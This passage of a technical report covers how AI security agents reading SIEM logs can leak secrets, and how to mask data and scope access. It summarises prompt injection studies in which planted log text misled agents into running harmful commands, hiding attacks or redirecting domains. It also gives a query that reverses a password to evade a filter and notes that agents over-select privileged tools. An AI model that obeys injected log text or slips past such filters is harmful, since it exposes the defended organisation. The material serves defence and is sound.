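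Shah also counted the trials in which a model ran any dangerous command, planted or not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 19.4% of trials with planted text and in none without it, so the text probably influenced it even though it never ran a planted command. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 15.6% of trials with planted text, including the 8.8% in which it ran the planted command. It also ran dangerous commands in 18% of trials without planted text, so there is reason for care in giving it command tools even when no attacker is involved.

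Microsoft's commercial filter for prompt injection caught only one of the 32 planted texts, and Google's caught none. Both detected the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format.

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues got higher success rates with injected text that imitated a diagnosis. They attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agents that repair faults in IT systems. A program sent faulty requests to three test applications so that their error records would contain a false explanation of the fault and a harmful "fix". The agents recommended or carried out that fix in 90% of 180 trials. Ten standard injection phrases all failed, even on the easiest target. An organisation that tests its agent only with well-known phrases could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is safe.

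The analyst's request can affect an agent's failure rate as much as the choice of model. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima (2026) hid injected text in a scheduled task on a Windows machine that the attacker already controlled, then measured how often a forensic agent failed to report the task. In 800 trials with four models, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 100%. When the analyst asked for specific steps and a fixed output format, three models always reported the task and the fourth missed it 12% of the time. With looser requests, one model missed it in nearly every trial.

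Some of these attacks also work outside the laboratory. In 2025, LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* described log text that made security assistants change the details of an attack, hide it or invent one. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* later named Microsoft as one of the vendors, and reported that Microsoft didn't consider the problem serious enough to fix immediately. In June 2026, the security company Tenet planted harmless test code in error reports, and coding assistants at more than 100 organisations ran it, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. In August, Tenet demonstrated an agent that reviewed blocked requests, redirected a company's domain to the attacker and reported the problem as solved.

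These tests make it likely that a determined outsider can sometimes use the logs to steer an agent. They are weaker evidence for the theft of secrets, because none of them measured how often an agent found a secret in a log record and passed it to an attacker. That takes several steps, which give a good model more chances to detect the attack.

### Routes that an attacker can use

An agent with no outbound tools can still leak a secret through its answer. Removing those tools is worthwhile, though. Shah points out that an agent that can only read logs can't run a planted command, however badly it is misled.

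A model can write a link to an attacker's server with a secret in the address. Anyone who clicks the link sends the secret to the attacker. Tenable (2025) found that Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises cloud logs, followed instructions an attacker had placed in the browser identifier of a web request. The victim only had to ask a question that made the assistant read the logs. Google's fix included stopping Cloud Assist from displaying malicious links, according to Hackread's *Google Patches “Gemini Trifecta” Vulnerabilities in Gemini AI Suite*. An administrator can take the same precaution by setting the agent's chat window to show links as plain text and load no outside images.

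An analyst who reads the agent's answer can also be misled into carrying out the attack. Some agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested supplemented the false diagnosis with true details the attacker had not provided, such as the web server's exact version. A busy analyst would find the diagnosis with these details more convincing than the attacker's own text.

An agent can leak data through a tool's built-in features, which are easy to overlook. Nakajima's forensic agent used Velociraptor, an investigation tool with a feature that sends data to an outside AI service for analysis. Nakajima showed how an attacker could misuse that feature to send sensitive data to their own server, but did not measure how often the attack worked. Elastic's HTTP API tools deserve the same scrutiny.

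A tool that accepts the secret can be more dangerous than a way to send the secret out. If an agent inside the company network can read R1 and run commands, an attacker could have it use the password to open the backup folder without ever learning the password themselves.

Models often refuse to repeat passwords, which keeps them out of the answer, but by then the application has already sent the query result to the model. Refusals can also be partial. In one of Shah's trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the attacker's web address from it, then ran the rest and changed a setting in what it took to be a live system. A model can also only refuse to repeat a secret that it recognises, and it may well miss a password in a user-name field.

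### Routes that need no attacker

An agent that reads a secret also makes copies of it during ordinary operation. Each copy has its own readers and retention period, and deleting the original record does not delete the copies.

**The model provider.** Microsoft lists ChatGPT and Claude among the applications that can connect to Sentinel's MCP server, and the choice of application determines which model reads the results. Elastic's connectors for OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock and Google Gemini call those providers directly. If the agent retrieves R3, another company holds a working token. This is disclosure but not necessarily misuse, and how much it matters depends on the contract and how long the provider keeps the text. Nakajima chose models that can run on an organisation's own computers partly to avoid this exposure.

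An analyst or an agent may copy a command line that contains a secret into a case ticket as evidence. Support staff and contractors who have no access to the SIEM can often read tickets, and companies may keep tickets for years after the log record is deleted. The intruder who breached Okta found session tokens in this kind of system.

When the owner of an Elastic conversation makes it public, everyone who can use that agent in the same workspace sees it in their list and can continue it. New queries presumably run with the permissions of whoever continues the conversation, but the old results stay visible.

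**Agent traces.** A trace is a record of what an agent did, which developers use to find faults. Elastic can store its agents' traces in data streams whose names begin with `traces-agent_builder.otel-`. Anyone who can read those streams can read everybody's traces, even if they can't read the original logs. A developer who monitors the company's applications may well have a role that covers `traces-*`, which includes these streams. If the traces include query results, the developer could then see records from a sign-in index that they have no permission to search.

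An administrator can check this by repeating the earlier made-up-word test for hidden fields, this time searching the trace stream after the agent has retrieved the test record. If the word appears, the trace stream needs permissions at least as strict as those on the most sensitive index the agent can read, and the administrator should replace the developers' `traces-*` with narrower names.

### Human analysts with the same access

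Analysts can already read R1 to R4, and nobody regards that as an emergency. Why worry more about an agent with the same permissions?

An agent's speed adds to the risk, because a colleague has less time to notice a wrong action and step in. In a simulation by Canale, people who reviewed every alert contained attacks after a median of 28.7 minutes, while a model that acted automatically took 8.9 minutes but contained far fewer attacks (17 against 32). The human figure depends on assumptions about working hours, but the model's faster response is unsurprising.

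The volume of records an agent can retrieve matters most for secrets like the password in R1, which somebody has to recognise by reading. Under the Splunk limits described earlier, an agent can retrieve 600,000 events an hour, while a person who skimmed one record every two seconds would get through 1,800. Volume matters less for R3, because a person can search for `access_token` and find it as quickly as an agent would.

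People and models can both be deceived, but none of these studies tested people on the same records. A cover story about a maintenance ticket might fool a tired analyst. An analyst would probably be more suspicious of a browser identifier that explained how to repair the web server, which is roughly what the agents in Pasquini and colleagues' tests believed. An attacker can also test a text on a copy of the model before sending it to the target. A text that works once may keep working on a model, while two analysts on different shifts are less predictable. One model in Nakajima's test missed the hidden task in all 50 trials of two of the four requests.

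In other respects, an analyst is the greater risk. An employee may look up a neighbour's records out of curiosity, sell a password or take it to their next job, and a company can't test a person's loyalty 50 times before hiring them. An organisation whose analysts can all read working passwords has a problem even without an agent. But an organisation that connects an agent will normally keep its analysts, so the agent's risks add to theirs.

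## Removing secrets before the agent can read them

Permissions control who can read a secret in the logs. If the secret isn't there, analysts, agents and intruders can't read it, however broad their access. An organisation can remove secrets in three places:

| Where | What this protects | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| in the program that writes the log | every copy of a new record | secrets in records already written |
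| on the way into the SIEM | everything the SIEM stores from then on | older records, and the log on the original machine |
| between the SIEM and the model | old and new records, but only from this agent | the secret in the SIEM |

### Not logging the secret

Changing the program that writes the log gives the best protection, and sometimes it is easy. The employee in R1 could have typed an asterisk in place of the password. `net use` would then have prompted for the password, and Windows would have logged only the asterisk. An unattended backup job can't respond to a prompt, but it can run under an account whose password Windows manages, so the command needs no password. The orders service in R3 could accept its token in a request header, which web servers don't normally log, instead of in the web address.

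Few organisations can change every program they use, though, and none can stop people from typing passwords into the wrong box, so most will also need to mask some secrets after a program has logged them.

### Masking R1 on its way in

Splunk can edit an event before writing it to disk. This rule covers the command in R1:

```
[process_start]
SEDCMD-netuse = s/(net use \\\\\S+) \S+( \/user:)/\1 XXXX\2/g
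```

The first line selects a type of event. The second looks for `net use` and a shared folder, then a single word, then `/user:`. It replaces the word and keeps the text on either side:

```
before   net use \\FS-03\backup Copper-Lantern-58 /user:svc_backup
after    net use \\FS-03\backup XXXX /user:svc_backup
```

An agent can still see who connected to which folder with which account. Unlike a search-time field filter, the rule also keeps the password out of the index files, so commands such as `walklex` can't retrieve it.

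The rule misses the password if the employee types `NET USE` in capitals, adds a drive letter before the folder, or puts the password after the account name. A broader pattern can catch these forms, but one that is too broad removes evidence. For example, one of two rules for passwords in command lines that geoffmorae posted on Splunk's forum replaced everything from the label `-sensitivePass=` to the end of the line. An attacker who knew the rule could put that label early in a command to hide the rest.

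geoffmorae's rules also had no effect on incoming events, though similar patterns worked in a search. Splunk's *Anonymize data* describes one way this can happen. If a forwarder has already parsed structured data, the indexer skips the steps in which it would normally apply masking, so the rule has to be on the forwarder. A `SEDCMD` rule also changes only the raw event. A longer method, the regular expression transform, can change other fields.

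Sentinel does the same job with a transformation, which the administrator writes as a KQL query. According to Microsoft, a transformation applies only to its own data flow, even if another flow sends records to the same destination. If servers in two offices send process logs through separate flows, the administrator has to mask the secrets in both. The query must also be fast, because Microsoft's *Data collection transformations in Azure Monitor* warns that data may be lost if the query takes more than 20 seconds.

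Elastic's ingest pipelines pass each document through a series of processors. These include `redact`, `remove` and `gsub`, which replaces text that matches a pattern. The pipeline has to handle every copy of the command, including the one in `process.args`, where `Copper-Lantern-58` appears without the `net use` and `/user:` that the pattern requires. The simplest solution is to remove that field.

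### Filtering query results

A filter between the SIEM and the model can mask secrets in records that the SIEM stored years ago. The small program described earlier, which runs fixed queries for an agent, could do this before it returns the results. The secrets then don't reach the model provider. They also stay out of the agent's traces if the agent software records only what the program returns. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) describes a redaction tool that developers can connect to a model through the Model Context Protocol.

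Elastic's older chat feature, AI Assistant, can anonymise data before sending it to a model. Documentation for an earlier version of the security assistant lists two settings for each field: whether to send it and whether to anonymise it. Anonymisation was off by default, so an administrator had to choose which fields to anonymise.

Agent Builder, the newer feature that runs Elastic's investigation agents, has no such protection, according to Elastic's *Compare Agent Builder and AI Assistant*. The comparison also says Agent Builder lacks chat sharing, which it now has, so the entry on anonymisation could be out of date too. But Elastic's privacy datasheet for AI features (2026) mentions no anonymisation step in Agent Builder and instead suggests Logstash, a program that processes data before it reaches Elasticsearch. Elastic's *AI chat experiences* describes AI Assistant as deprecated, so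 a company that relies on its anonymisation could lose that protection when it switches to Agent Builder.

A result filter is much weaker if the agent can write its own queries. This one returns every `net use` command backwards:

```
FROM logs-process-*
| WHERE program == "net.exe"
| EVAL x = REVERSE(command_line)
| KEEP x
```

The result for R1 contains the password in reverse, `85-nretnaL-reppoC`. A filter that matches `net use` won't mask it, and a capable model can easily reverse it again. A misled agent could also leave the password out of the results and test guesses by counting the records that match each one. A result filter is therefore best combined with fixed queries. Masking before storage prevents both attacks, because the stored records don't contain the password.

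### How well detectors find secrets

The rule for R1 works because its author knew what to look for. To find other secrets, an organisation needs a detector. Researchers usually measure detectors by recall, the share of real secrets found, and precision, the share of flagged items that are real secrets. A detector with low recall leaves many secrets readable, while one with low precision removes harmless text that an investigator may need.

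Patterns are the most common method. *SDLog* collected 41 of them from research papers and three companies, then tested them on 32,000 log lines from 16 systems. One pattern for hardware addresses found none because it matched an address only if the line contained no other text. After a small change, it found all of them. Recall for web addresses ranged from 9% to 99% depending on the order of the best patterns, because an earlier pattern could overwrite part of an address before the right one ran.

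*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested three scanners that look for secrets in source code by changing the text around each secret. Gitleaks 8.21.2, a widely used scanner, missed six of the nine types it could otherwise detect when certain characters followed the secret, including the ampersand, which separates values in a web address. The token in R3 comes last in its address, but many tokens are followed by other values. Another scanner, TruffleHog, found Amazon access keys only when the matching secret key was nearby, and a log record may well contain just one of the two.

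Trained classifiers use the surrounding words as well as the value. *SDLog* trained one that outperformed pattern matching and, after training on 100 examples from the target system, found 99.5% of the sensitive items. This figure is probably inflated, because the 32,000 log lines follow only 1,363 templates, so many test lines would have resembled the training examples. The classifier looks for items such as addresses and user names, but not passwords.

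OpenAI's Privacy Filter does look for passwords and keys, and is small enough to run on a laptop. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports high recall for secrets in source code, but only 36% recall on invented examples that contained a secret and no other text. R2 is similar to those examples, because nothing in a user-name field suggests a password.

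| Detector | Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| best pattern for network addresses | log lines | 92% | 85% |
| best pattern for user names | log lines | 35% | 72% |
| *SDLog*'s classifier, on systems new to it | log lines | 95% | 91% |
| Privacy Filter, secrets | source code | 75% | 96.5% |
| Privacy Filter, secrets with a clue before them | invented sentences | 99% | 71% |
| Privacy Filter, secrets alone | invented examples | 100% | 36% |

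Large language models can judge context better, but there is little evidence from logs. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a Llama model to separate real secrets from false matches among 3,000 candidates that patterns had found. The model scored 0.985 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. That score excludes secrets that the patterns missed, and half the candidates were real, a far higher share than in a log store.

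*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models on 200 documents such as forms, emails and medical records. The leading general models averaged 0.71 out of 1 on a score that penalises both missed items and unnecessary redactions, compared with 0.58 for Privacy Filter. People who did part of the same task hid 89% of the items that should always be hidden, but only 48% of those whose sensitivity depended on context. A company therefore has to decide what counts as personal data before it can measure how well a detector works.

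### What a detector leaves behind

Take the earlier example of a SIEM that receives 100 million records a day, one in a million of which contains a secret. The number of secrets left readable each day is:

```
records × share containing a secret × (1 − recall)
```

| Recall | Secrets left each day | Secrets left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | 3.5 | about 1,280 |
| 71% | 29 | about 10,600 |
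| 36% | 64 | about 23,400 |

Even the best of these detectors would leave more than a thousand secrets, and an attacker may need only one. The missed secrets are also likely to be alike, since in Mishra's main comparison each scanner found either every secret of a given type or none. If 20 of the 100 daily secrets were tokens in a format that the scanner didn't know, all 7,300 would remain after a year, and an attacker might find them all with one search for their label.

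False alarms can outnumber real finds because secrets are rare. A detector that wrongly masked one harmless record in 10,000 would damage about 10,000 records a day while hiding at most 100 secrets, a precision of about 1%. Privacy Filter's 75% precision comes from source code full of strings that resemble credentials, so an organisation shouldn't expect that figure on ordinary logs.

Results from one company may not apply to another either. *SecretSifter* (2026), which describes a secret detector for web traffic, warns that its recall figures come from one organisation whose credential types the developer already knew. A team can measure its own recall by putting a few hundred fake secrets through its programs and searching for those the detector missed.

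The volume of data also affects which detector is practical. A SIEM that receives 100 million records a day takes in about 1,160 every second, and running a large language model on each one is expensive. Patterns or a small classifier can mask secrets in every record on arrival. Because an agent reads only a tiny fraction of the records, a larger model can check just the results the agent is about to read.

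### Hashes and substitutes

Replacing every user name with `XXXX` would prevent an agent from distinguishing 50 failures on one account from one failure on each of 50 accounts. Hashing the names lets the agent link equal values but, as with Splunk's field filters, an attacker can check guesses against the hashes. The fewer possible values there are, the less protection hashing provides.

A ten-digit telephone number has 10 billion possible values. The table below assumes that a laptop can calculate 10 million SHA-256 hashes a second and a fast graphics card 10 billion, which are realistic round figures:

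| Hashed value | Possibilities | Laptop | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten-digit telephone number | 10 billion | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| the same, with a known three-digit area code | 10 million | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |
| IPv4 network address | 4.3 billion | 7 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| two words from a list of 20,000 and two digits | 40 billion | 67 minutes | 4 seconds |
| random 128-bit token | about 3 × 10³⁸ | not feasible | not feasible |

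The password in R1 has the form shown in the fourth row, so hashing it would give almost no protection. A plain hash is safe for a long random token.

A keyed hash, such as HMAC, mixes a secret key into the calculation, so an attacker without the key can't test guesses on their own computer. They may still be able to test a few through the logs. If they type a telephone number into a sign-in page and can read the resulting record, they learn that number's keyed hash and can search for it in other records. Each guess needs a new record, so this works for checking one person's number but not for trying 10 billion.

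Tokenisation replaces each value with a random substitute and keeps the pairs in a separate table. No calculation can turn the substitute back into the value, so protection depends on who can read the table. An agent could report that `user-4821` had 50 failed sign-ins, and an analyst with access to the table could look up the name.

Consistent substitutes may also help the model reason. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that anonymised text generally made models perform worse, but that reversible methods, such as consistent pseudonyms, reduced performance less than deleting values did. Telling the models about the anonymisation didn't help. Saha and colleagues found little loss on the tasks they tried. Neither result is specific to security investigations, where one lost address could matter a great deal, so a team should compare its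 agent's answers on past cases with and without masking.

### Testing masking on the four records

These tests assume that the agent can read all three stores and that the rules cover every copy of each value:

| Rule applied on arrival | What the agent loses | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|
| mask the password after `net use` | nothing it needs | 2 |
| mask the value after `access_token=` | nothing it needs | 2 |
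| replace user names outside `example.com` with a keyed hash | the text of unfamiliar names | 2 |
| all three | the text of unfamiliar names | 0 |

With all three rules applied, the agent can still connect dpatel to `svc_backup`, see which page failed in R3 and count repeated guesses at the same account name. None of the permissions tested earlier hid all three secrets while leaving this much evidence. But this test makes masking look more effective than it is, because anyone writing rules for these records can see the secrets beforehand. Another program that passes passwords differently would need a fourth rule.

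### Lost evidence and old records

A false alarm does the most harm when the masked text is evidence. Encoded PowerShell commands, like the one in the jsmith case, are long strings that look random, much like access keys. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter can mistake such strings for secrets, as well as hashes, which investigators use to identify malicious files. The filter's label for private web addresses also covers some IP addresses, so a team that masks every category could remove the attacker's address. The filter labels each item it finds, so the team can choose to mask only secrets.

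Masking on arrival can also break detections, as a search-time filter can, but an administrator can't recover the masked values by switching it off, because the SIEM never stored them. Before deploying a new masking rule, a team should run it on a copy of recent data and check whether the same detections still fire.

New rules don't remove secrets from records that are already stored. Microsoft explains that running a transformation's query on a table doesn't change the data in it. For Splunk, Brodsky and Bjerkeland suggest copying the event to another index with the password masked, then deleting the original. This works for a few passwords once someone has found them.

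It is often easier to keep the agent away from old data than to mask it. In Elastic, a fixed start date in the agent's role can exclude all data from before masking began, and the date never needs updating.

### Keeping a masked copy for the agent

Masking data on arrival normally hides the original values from everyone. A commenter on Microsoft's announcement of transformations passed on a customer's question about showing masked data to analysts and the original to administrators. Storing the original with restricted access alongside the masked copy, as PickleRick suggested for card numbers, makes this possible.

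TekStream's *Routing PII Data to Multiple Indexes* shows the Splunk settings for this. In Sentinel, a transformation can help send data to more than one destination, according to Microsoft's *Transformations in data collection rules (DCRs)*. In Elastic, Logstash can write both copies.

The agent's role should list only the masked copy, by its exact name, because a wildcard could also match the originals. Detections can keep running on the originals, but the team should also mask the resulting alerts, which can contain the same secrets. If the agent needs a hidden value, it can give an analyst the record's time and host so the analyst can look it up.

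The main cost is storing the same events twice. A company that keeps the masked copy for a year and the originals for 30 days needs about 8% more storage than if it kept only the masked copy, but it may pay twice for ingestion if its licence charges by volume. The originals also remain a target for intruders, so the company should keep them only as long as investigations require.

### Replacing the leaked secret

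Masking R1 in Splunk doesn't remove the password from the Windows log on FS-02, backups or earlier search results. Anyone who copied the password can still use it, so the company has to change the password of `svc_backup` and revoke the token in R3, even if it masks every copy it can find.

Brodsky and Bjerkeland describe how to automate this for passwords like the one in R2. Once their search has found the likely owner, the procedure checks that the account exists, sets a new password and emails it to the user. They also suggest ending the user's sessions, because someone who has already signed in may not need the password again. Sending a secure reset link would be better than emailing another password.

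For R1, the company should change the `net use` command before it changes the backup account's password. Otherwise, Windows will log the new password the next time an employee types it to connect. A search for the masked text `XXXX /user:` lists the accounts whose passwords people are still typing.

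## How much access an investigation needs

To limit an agent to the data it needs, an administrator has to know beforehand which data that is. In the jsmith case, the decisive records were outside the sign-in index.

### The argument for broad access

Each result in an investigation determines where to look next. For example, a sign-in record contains an address, the address leads to a workstation, and the workstation's process records name a file that arrived by email. Any list of the stores an investigation will need is therefore partly a guess when written beforehand. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that fixed permissions can leave out access a task requires while granting unrelated sensitive access.

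The best-known test on Sentinel data supports this argument. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 57 tables of logs from eight simulated multi-stage attacks on a fictional company. Each of its 589 test questions starts from one alert and asks for a detail connected with another, such as an account's security identifier. Agents have to work out the structure of the tables for themselves and combine information from several of them. In one example, the agent found a user in the sign-in logs and followed that user through two email tables before reaching the identifier. A correct answer scored 1, and a wrong answer could earn part of a point for intermediate findings. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606. Today's leading models are newer and would probably do better.

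*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark with longer attacks, developed by researchers at a security vendor. It simulates the logs of two companies and inserts 74 kinds of attack. Only four are single actions with a direct indicator. Another 44 unfold over hours and leave ambiguous traces in several kinds of log, and 26 last for days. Agents using GPT-5.5 reported 91% to 96% of the expected findings. They clearly outperformed fixed playbooks, which ran a set sequence of queries for each alert type and had a model write up the results. An agent restricted to fixed queries may therefore miss attacks that a freer one would find.

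There is also some evidence for the earlier concern that an agent may treat an empty result as proof that nothing happened. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent designs on 1,247 alerts in a live SIEM. One common design dismissed 98.6% of real attacks when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Permissions didn't cause the empty results in this test, and some attacks may have been harder to search for. Nearly all the attacks were web scans, and the model was the older GPT-4.1. Still, an agent that takes its own failed search as a sign that nothing happened will probably make the same mistake when a filter hides the evidence.

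### The replies

Many alerts can be investigated with only a few kinds of log. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a large internet company uses on real alerts. The agent fills in query templates for three databases, which hold process, file and network activity. It has handled 53,849 alerts, and analysts who checked 980 of its results found more than 96% correct. In a separate test on 175 cases, it found the attacker's point of entry in 92.2%, compared with 61.1% for the company's earlier system, in which a model wrote queries with little guidance. Many of the test cases were difficult for the earlier system, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary alerts.

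This is good evidence that an agent can work well with a short list of stores, but it doesn't show that it could work with fewer fields or a shorter history. SherAgent depends heavily on command lines, the field most likely to contain a password like the one in R1. In a sample of 596 alerts, most attacks ended within four hours, but a few lasted more than a day and some up to a month. Expired logs caused 61.8% of the agent's errors, and a strict time limit would have the same effect.

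An even narrower system could recognise a simple attack. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) gave small models half an hour of one web server's logs, up to four preset queries, one query they wrote themselves and a keyword search. The models recognised the attack in 93% of runs on average, and in none without the searches. But the attack included hundreds of failed logins, which are easy to count. GPT-5-mini also called every harmless period "uncertain".

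Broad access doesn't guarantee a good investigation. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) let five models run unrestricted queries on databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. The models had no alert to start from, which made their task harder than an investigation that begins with one.

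When an agent needs more access, a person can approve a wider search. If a team has 300 alerts a day and one in five needs approval, reviewing the 60 requests at two minutes each would take two hours. Investigating all 300 by hand would take 50 to 100 hours, at the 10 to 20 minutes per alert that Li and colleagues report. A tired analyst may approve everything, so each request should name the store, the account or machine, the period and the reason.

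The agent shouldn't decide for itself how much access an investigation needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and do so more often after a tool fails. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labelling each tool with its privileges helps, especially with an instruction to use the least powerful one. Labels are worth adding, but an agent can ignore them.

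### What tests of restricted access show

The closest thing to a test of narrower access is a small experiment by Wu and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o different sets of tables and measured its average score:

| Tables the agent could read | Logs from one incident | Logs from all 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| alerts and raw logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

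In Wu and colleagues' experiment, removing every raw log improved the score by more than three-quarters. This is not strong evidence for narrow access, because they had built the questions from the alert tables, which therefore contained the answers. The experiment does show that irrelevant tables can distract a model, though newer models may be less easily distracted. When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the number of events, one GPT-5.5 agent still reported 92% of the expected findings.

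Amouyal and colleagues also tested a team of specialist agents, each with tools for one area, such as identity or email, and a coordinator that combined their findings. Switching from a single agent to the team raised the share of expected findings that Claude Opus 4.7 reported from 89% to 91%, but lowered Gemini Pro's from 82% to 37%. The specialists together could still read everything, so the test divided access among agents without reducing the total.

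Other tests varied the model or the tools but kept the data the same. For example, Elastic's benchmark gives every model the same 21 tasks, tools and logs. No published benchmark seems to have measured how many attacks an agent misses, or how many secrets it avoids reading, when an administrator narrows its permissions.

The simulator that Amouyal and colleagues released would suit such an experiment, because researchers could add fake secrets and injected instructions to its logs. The same agent would investigate the same attacks, along with a set of harmless alerts, under five conditions:

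| What the agent can read | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| everything | the baseline |
| only the stores usually needed for that type of alert | the total cost of narrow access |
| the same stores, with a list of what is hidden | how much of the cost comes from misreading empty results |
| the same, plus wider searches that a person approves | how much approval recovers |
| everything, with secrets masked | the cost of masking alone |

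Running each of the 74 attacks five times would take 370 investigations per condition, plus those for the harmless alerts. Researchers should count missed attacks, false alarms, secrets retrieved and secrets that reached an attacker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also measuring wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users. Without those measures, an agent that can read nothing would look perfectly secure.

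Until someone runs this experiment, an organisation can get a rough answer from its own query logs. If analysts closed 180 of their last 200 sign-in alerts without searching outside the sign-in logs, an agent limited to those logs could probably handle most of them. The analysts may have missed attacks, so the sample should include some confirmed incidents.

### Necessity and data minimisation in European law

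The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most security logs, because user names, network addresses and locations can identify people. A company usually justifies processing them by its "legitimate interests". It must have such an interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people in the logs must not outweigh it. Recital 49 recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but only for processing that is "strictly necessary and proportionate". The EU's Court of Justice has held that processing isn't necessary if the company could reasonably achieve the same aim just as effectively in a less intrusive way.

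The GDPR also requires data minimisation: personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Because the data must be adequate, the rule doesn't require a company to leave its agent without evidence. But a company that lawfully collects a log must still justify who can read it, and its default settings must limit both the amount of personal data it collects and access to that data.

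If an alert concerns Maria Keller, her recent sign-ins are clearly relevant and her salary isn't. Her colleagues' sign-ins are a harder case. The agent may need them to find out whether one address tried to sign in to 50 accounts, but it might do this just as well with substitutes for their names. This hasn't been tested, but if a test showed that substitutes work as well, the company would struggle to make a legal case that the agent needs the real names.

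The result of the necessity test depends on how the company describes its purpose. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that companies tend to define purposes broadly, for example as "improving services". "Security" is nearly as broad and could justify almost any search. "Assessing alerts about suspicious sign-ins" is narrow enough to judge whether each field is needed. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes databases that check the purpose of a request before granting access. Ordinary roles in Splunk, Sentinel and Elastic grant access based on identity, so the nearest equivalent is a separate identity for each purpose.

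In January 2026, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a closely related law, published an early report on agentic AI. The risks it listed included purposes that are too broad and agents that process more personal information than a task needs. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) found that agents often retrieve more sensitive data than a task requires, and that evaluators who look only at the final answer don't notice. To show that its agent follows the rules, a company needs a record of the agent's queries.

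### One agent for suspicious sign-ins

The following design is for an agent that starts when an alert reports a suspicious sign-in. The agent can close the alert, pass it to an analyst or request a wider search. It can read each sign-in's time, result, user name, address, location and device. The design replaces any user name that isn't a real account with a keyed hash, which hides the password in R2.

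The agent can also read a short list of alerts from other detection rules, which shows only each alert's time, rule name, severity, account and machine. In the jsmith case, a rule that detected Word starting PowerShell would have added an entry to this list without exposing the command line.

| | Splunk | Sentinel | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores | `signin_masked`, `alerts_brief` | `SigninLogs`, `SecurityAlert` | `logs-signin-masked`, `logs-alerts-brief` |
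| Record filter | none | each query covers one account, address or device | a fixed start date |
| Hidden fields | left out of both copies | removed by a small program | left out of both copies |
| Time limit | 30 days, in the role | 30 days, in each query | start date 30 days before the key's creation; key expires after 30 days |
| Tools | `splunk_run_query` only | fixed queries only | `execute_esql` and the built-in tools |
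| Identity | its own account with one role | a managed identity that only the program uses | a restricted API key |
| R1 | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| R2 | readable, without the password | readable, without the password | readable, without the password |
| R3 | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| R4 | readable, except the `name` field | readable, except the `name` field | readable, except the `name` field |
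| Secrets the agent can read | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secrets open to someone who takes over the identity | 0 | at least 1 | 0 |

In Splunk and Elastic, the agent searches masked copies, so it can write its own queries. The Splunk role should not import any other role, because the agent may then inherit access to the original index. In Elastic, the built-in tools that administrators can't remove are less of a concern, because the key limits them to the same two data streams. The key covers 60 days of records by the time it expires.

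The Elastic key also needs permission to use Agent Builder. According to Elastic, an administrator can restrict that permission to one Kibana space (a separate area of the web interface) and leave out access to connectors and workflows if the agent doesn't use them. Giving the agent its own space should prevent it from reading conversations that analysts have made public in their spaces.

Sentinel needs a different arrangement because its own agent tools require a role that can read the whole data lake. The program uses an identity that an Azure condition limits to two tables. It runs the fixed queries and replaces unfamiliar user names before passing on the results. The workspace must also be set to "Require workspace permissions". The identity can still read the password in R2 and any secret that a detection rule copied into an alert, so the program needs as much protection as an analyst's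 account.

None of the three versions filters by region, because many sign-in alerts depend on comparing two places, as with Maria Keller's sign-ins from Leeds and Madrid. The 30-day limit is a judgement. It is much longer than most attacks and lets the agent check whether someone has used a device before, but it would miss the start of the longest attacks.

Leaving out fields also protects the agent from some prompt injection. The agent never reads the browser's user-agent string, and an instruction typed into the user-name box reaches it only as a hash. The rule that decides which user names to hash should compare them with the list of real accounts, because an attacker could get `close.this.alert@example.com` past a rule that checked only the domain. The alert that starts the agent should also contain only the fields the agent is allowed to read.

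The agent should close an alert only if it finds positive evidence of a harmless explanation. Tsegai and colleagues built a similar rule into a new design, in which one agent also challenges another's conclusion and a third decides between them. This design missed 3.1% of attacks, compared with 40.4% for the best earlier design, and passed 18.4% of alerts to analysts. The sign-in agent's instructions should also list the logs it can't see.

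### Testing the scope with marked records

An administrator can check the design by extending the earlier made-up-word test to every restriction. Running the searches directly with the agent's identity is better than asking the agent to try them, because a model might refuse or stop early.

| Test record | Expected result |
|---|---|
| a program start with `walnut-test-1` in its command line | no record |
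| a failed sign-in with `walnut-test-2` as the user name | a record with a hash in place of the word |
| a web request containing `access_token=walnut-test-3` | no record |
| a successful sign-in by a test account | a readable record |
| a sign-in by the same account from before the time limit | no record |

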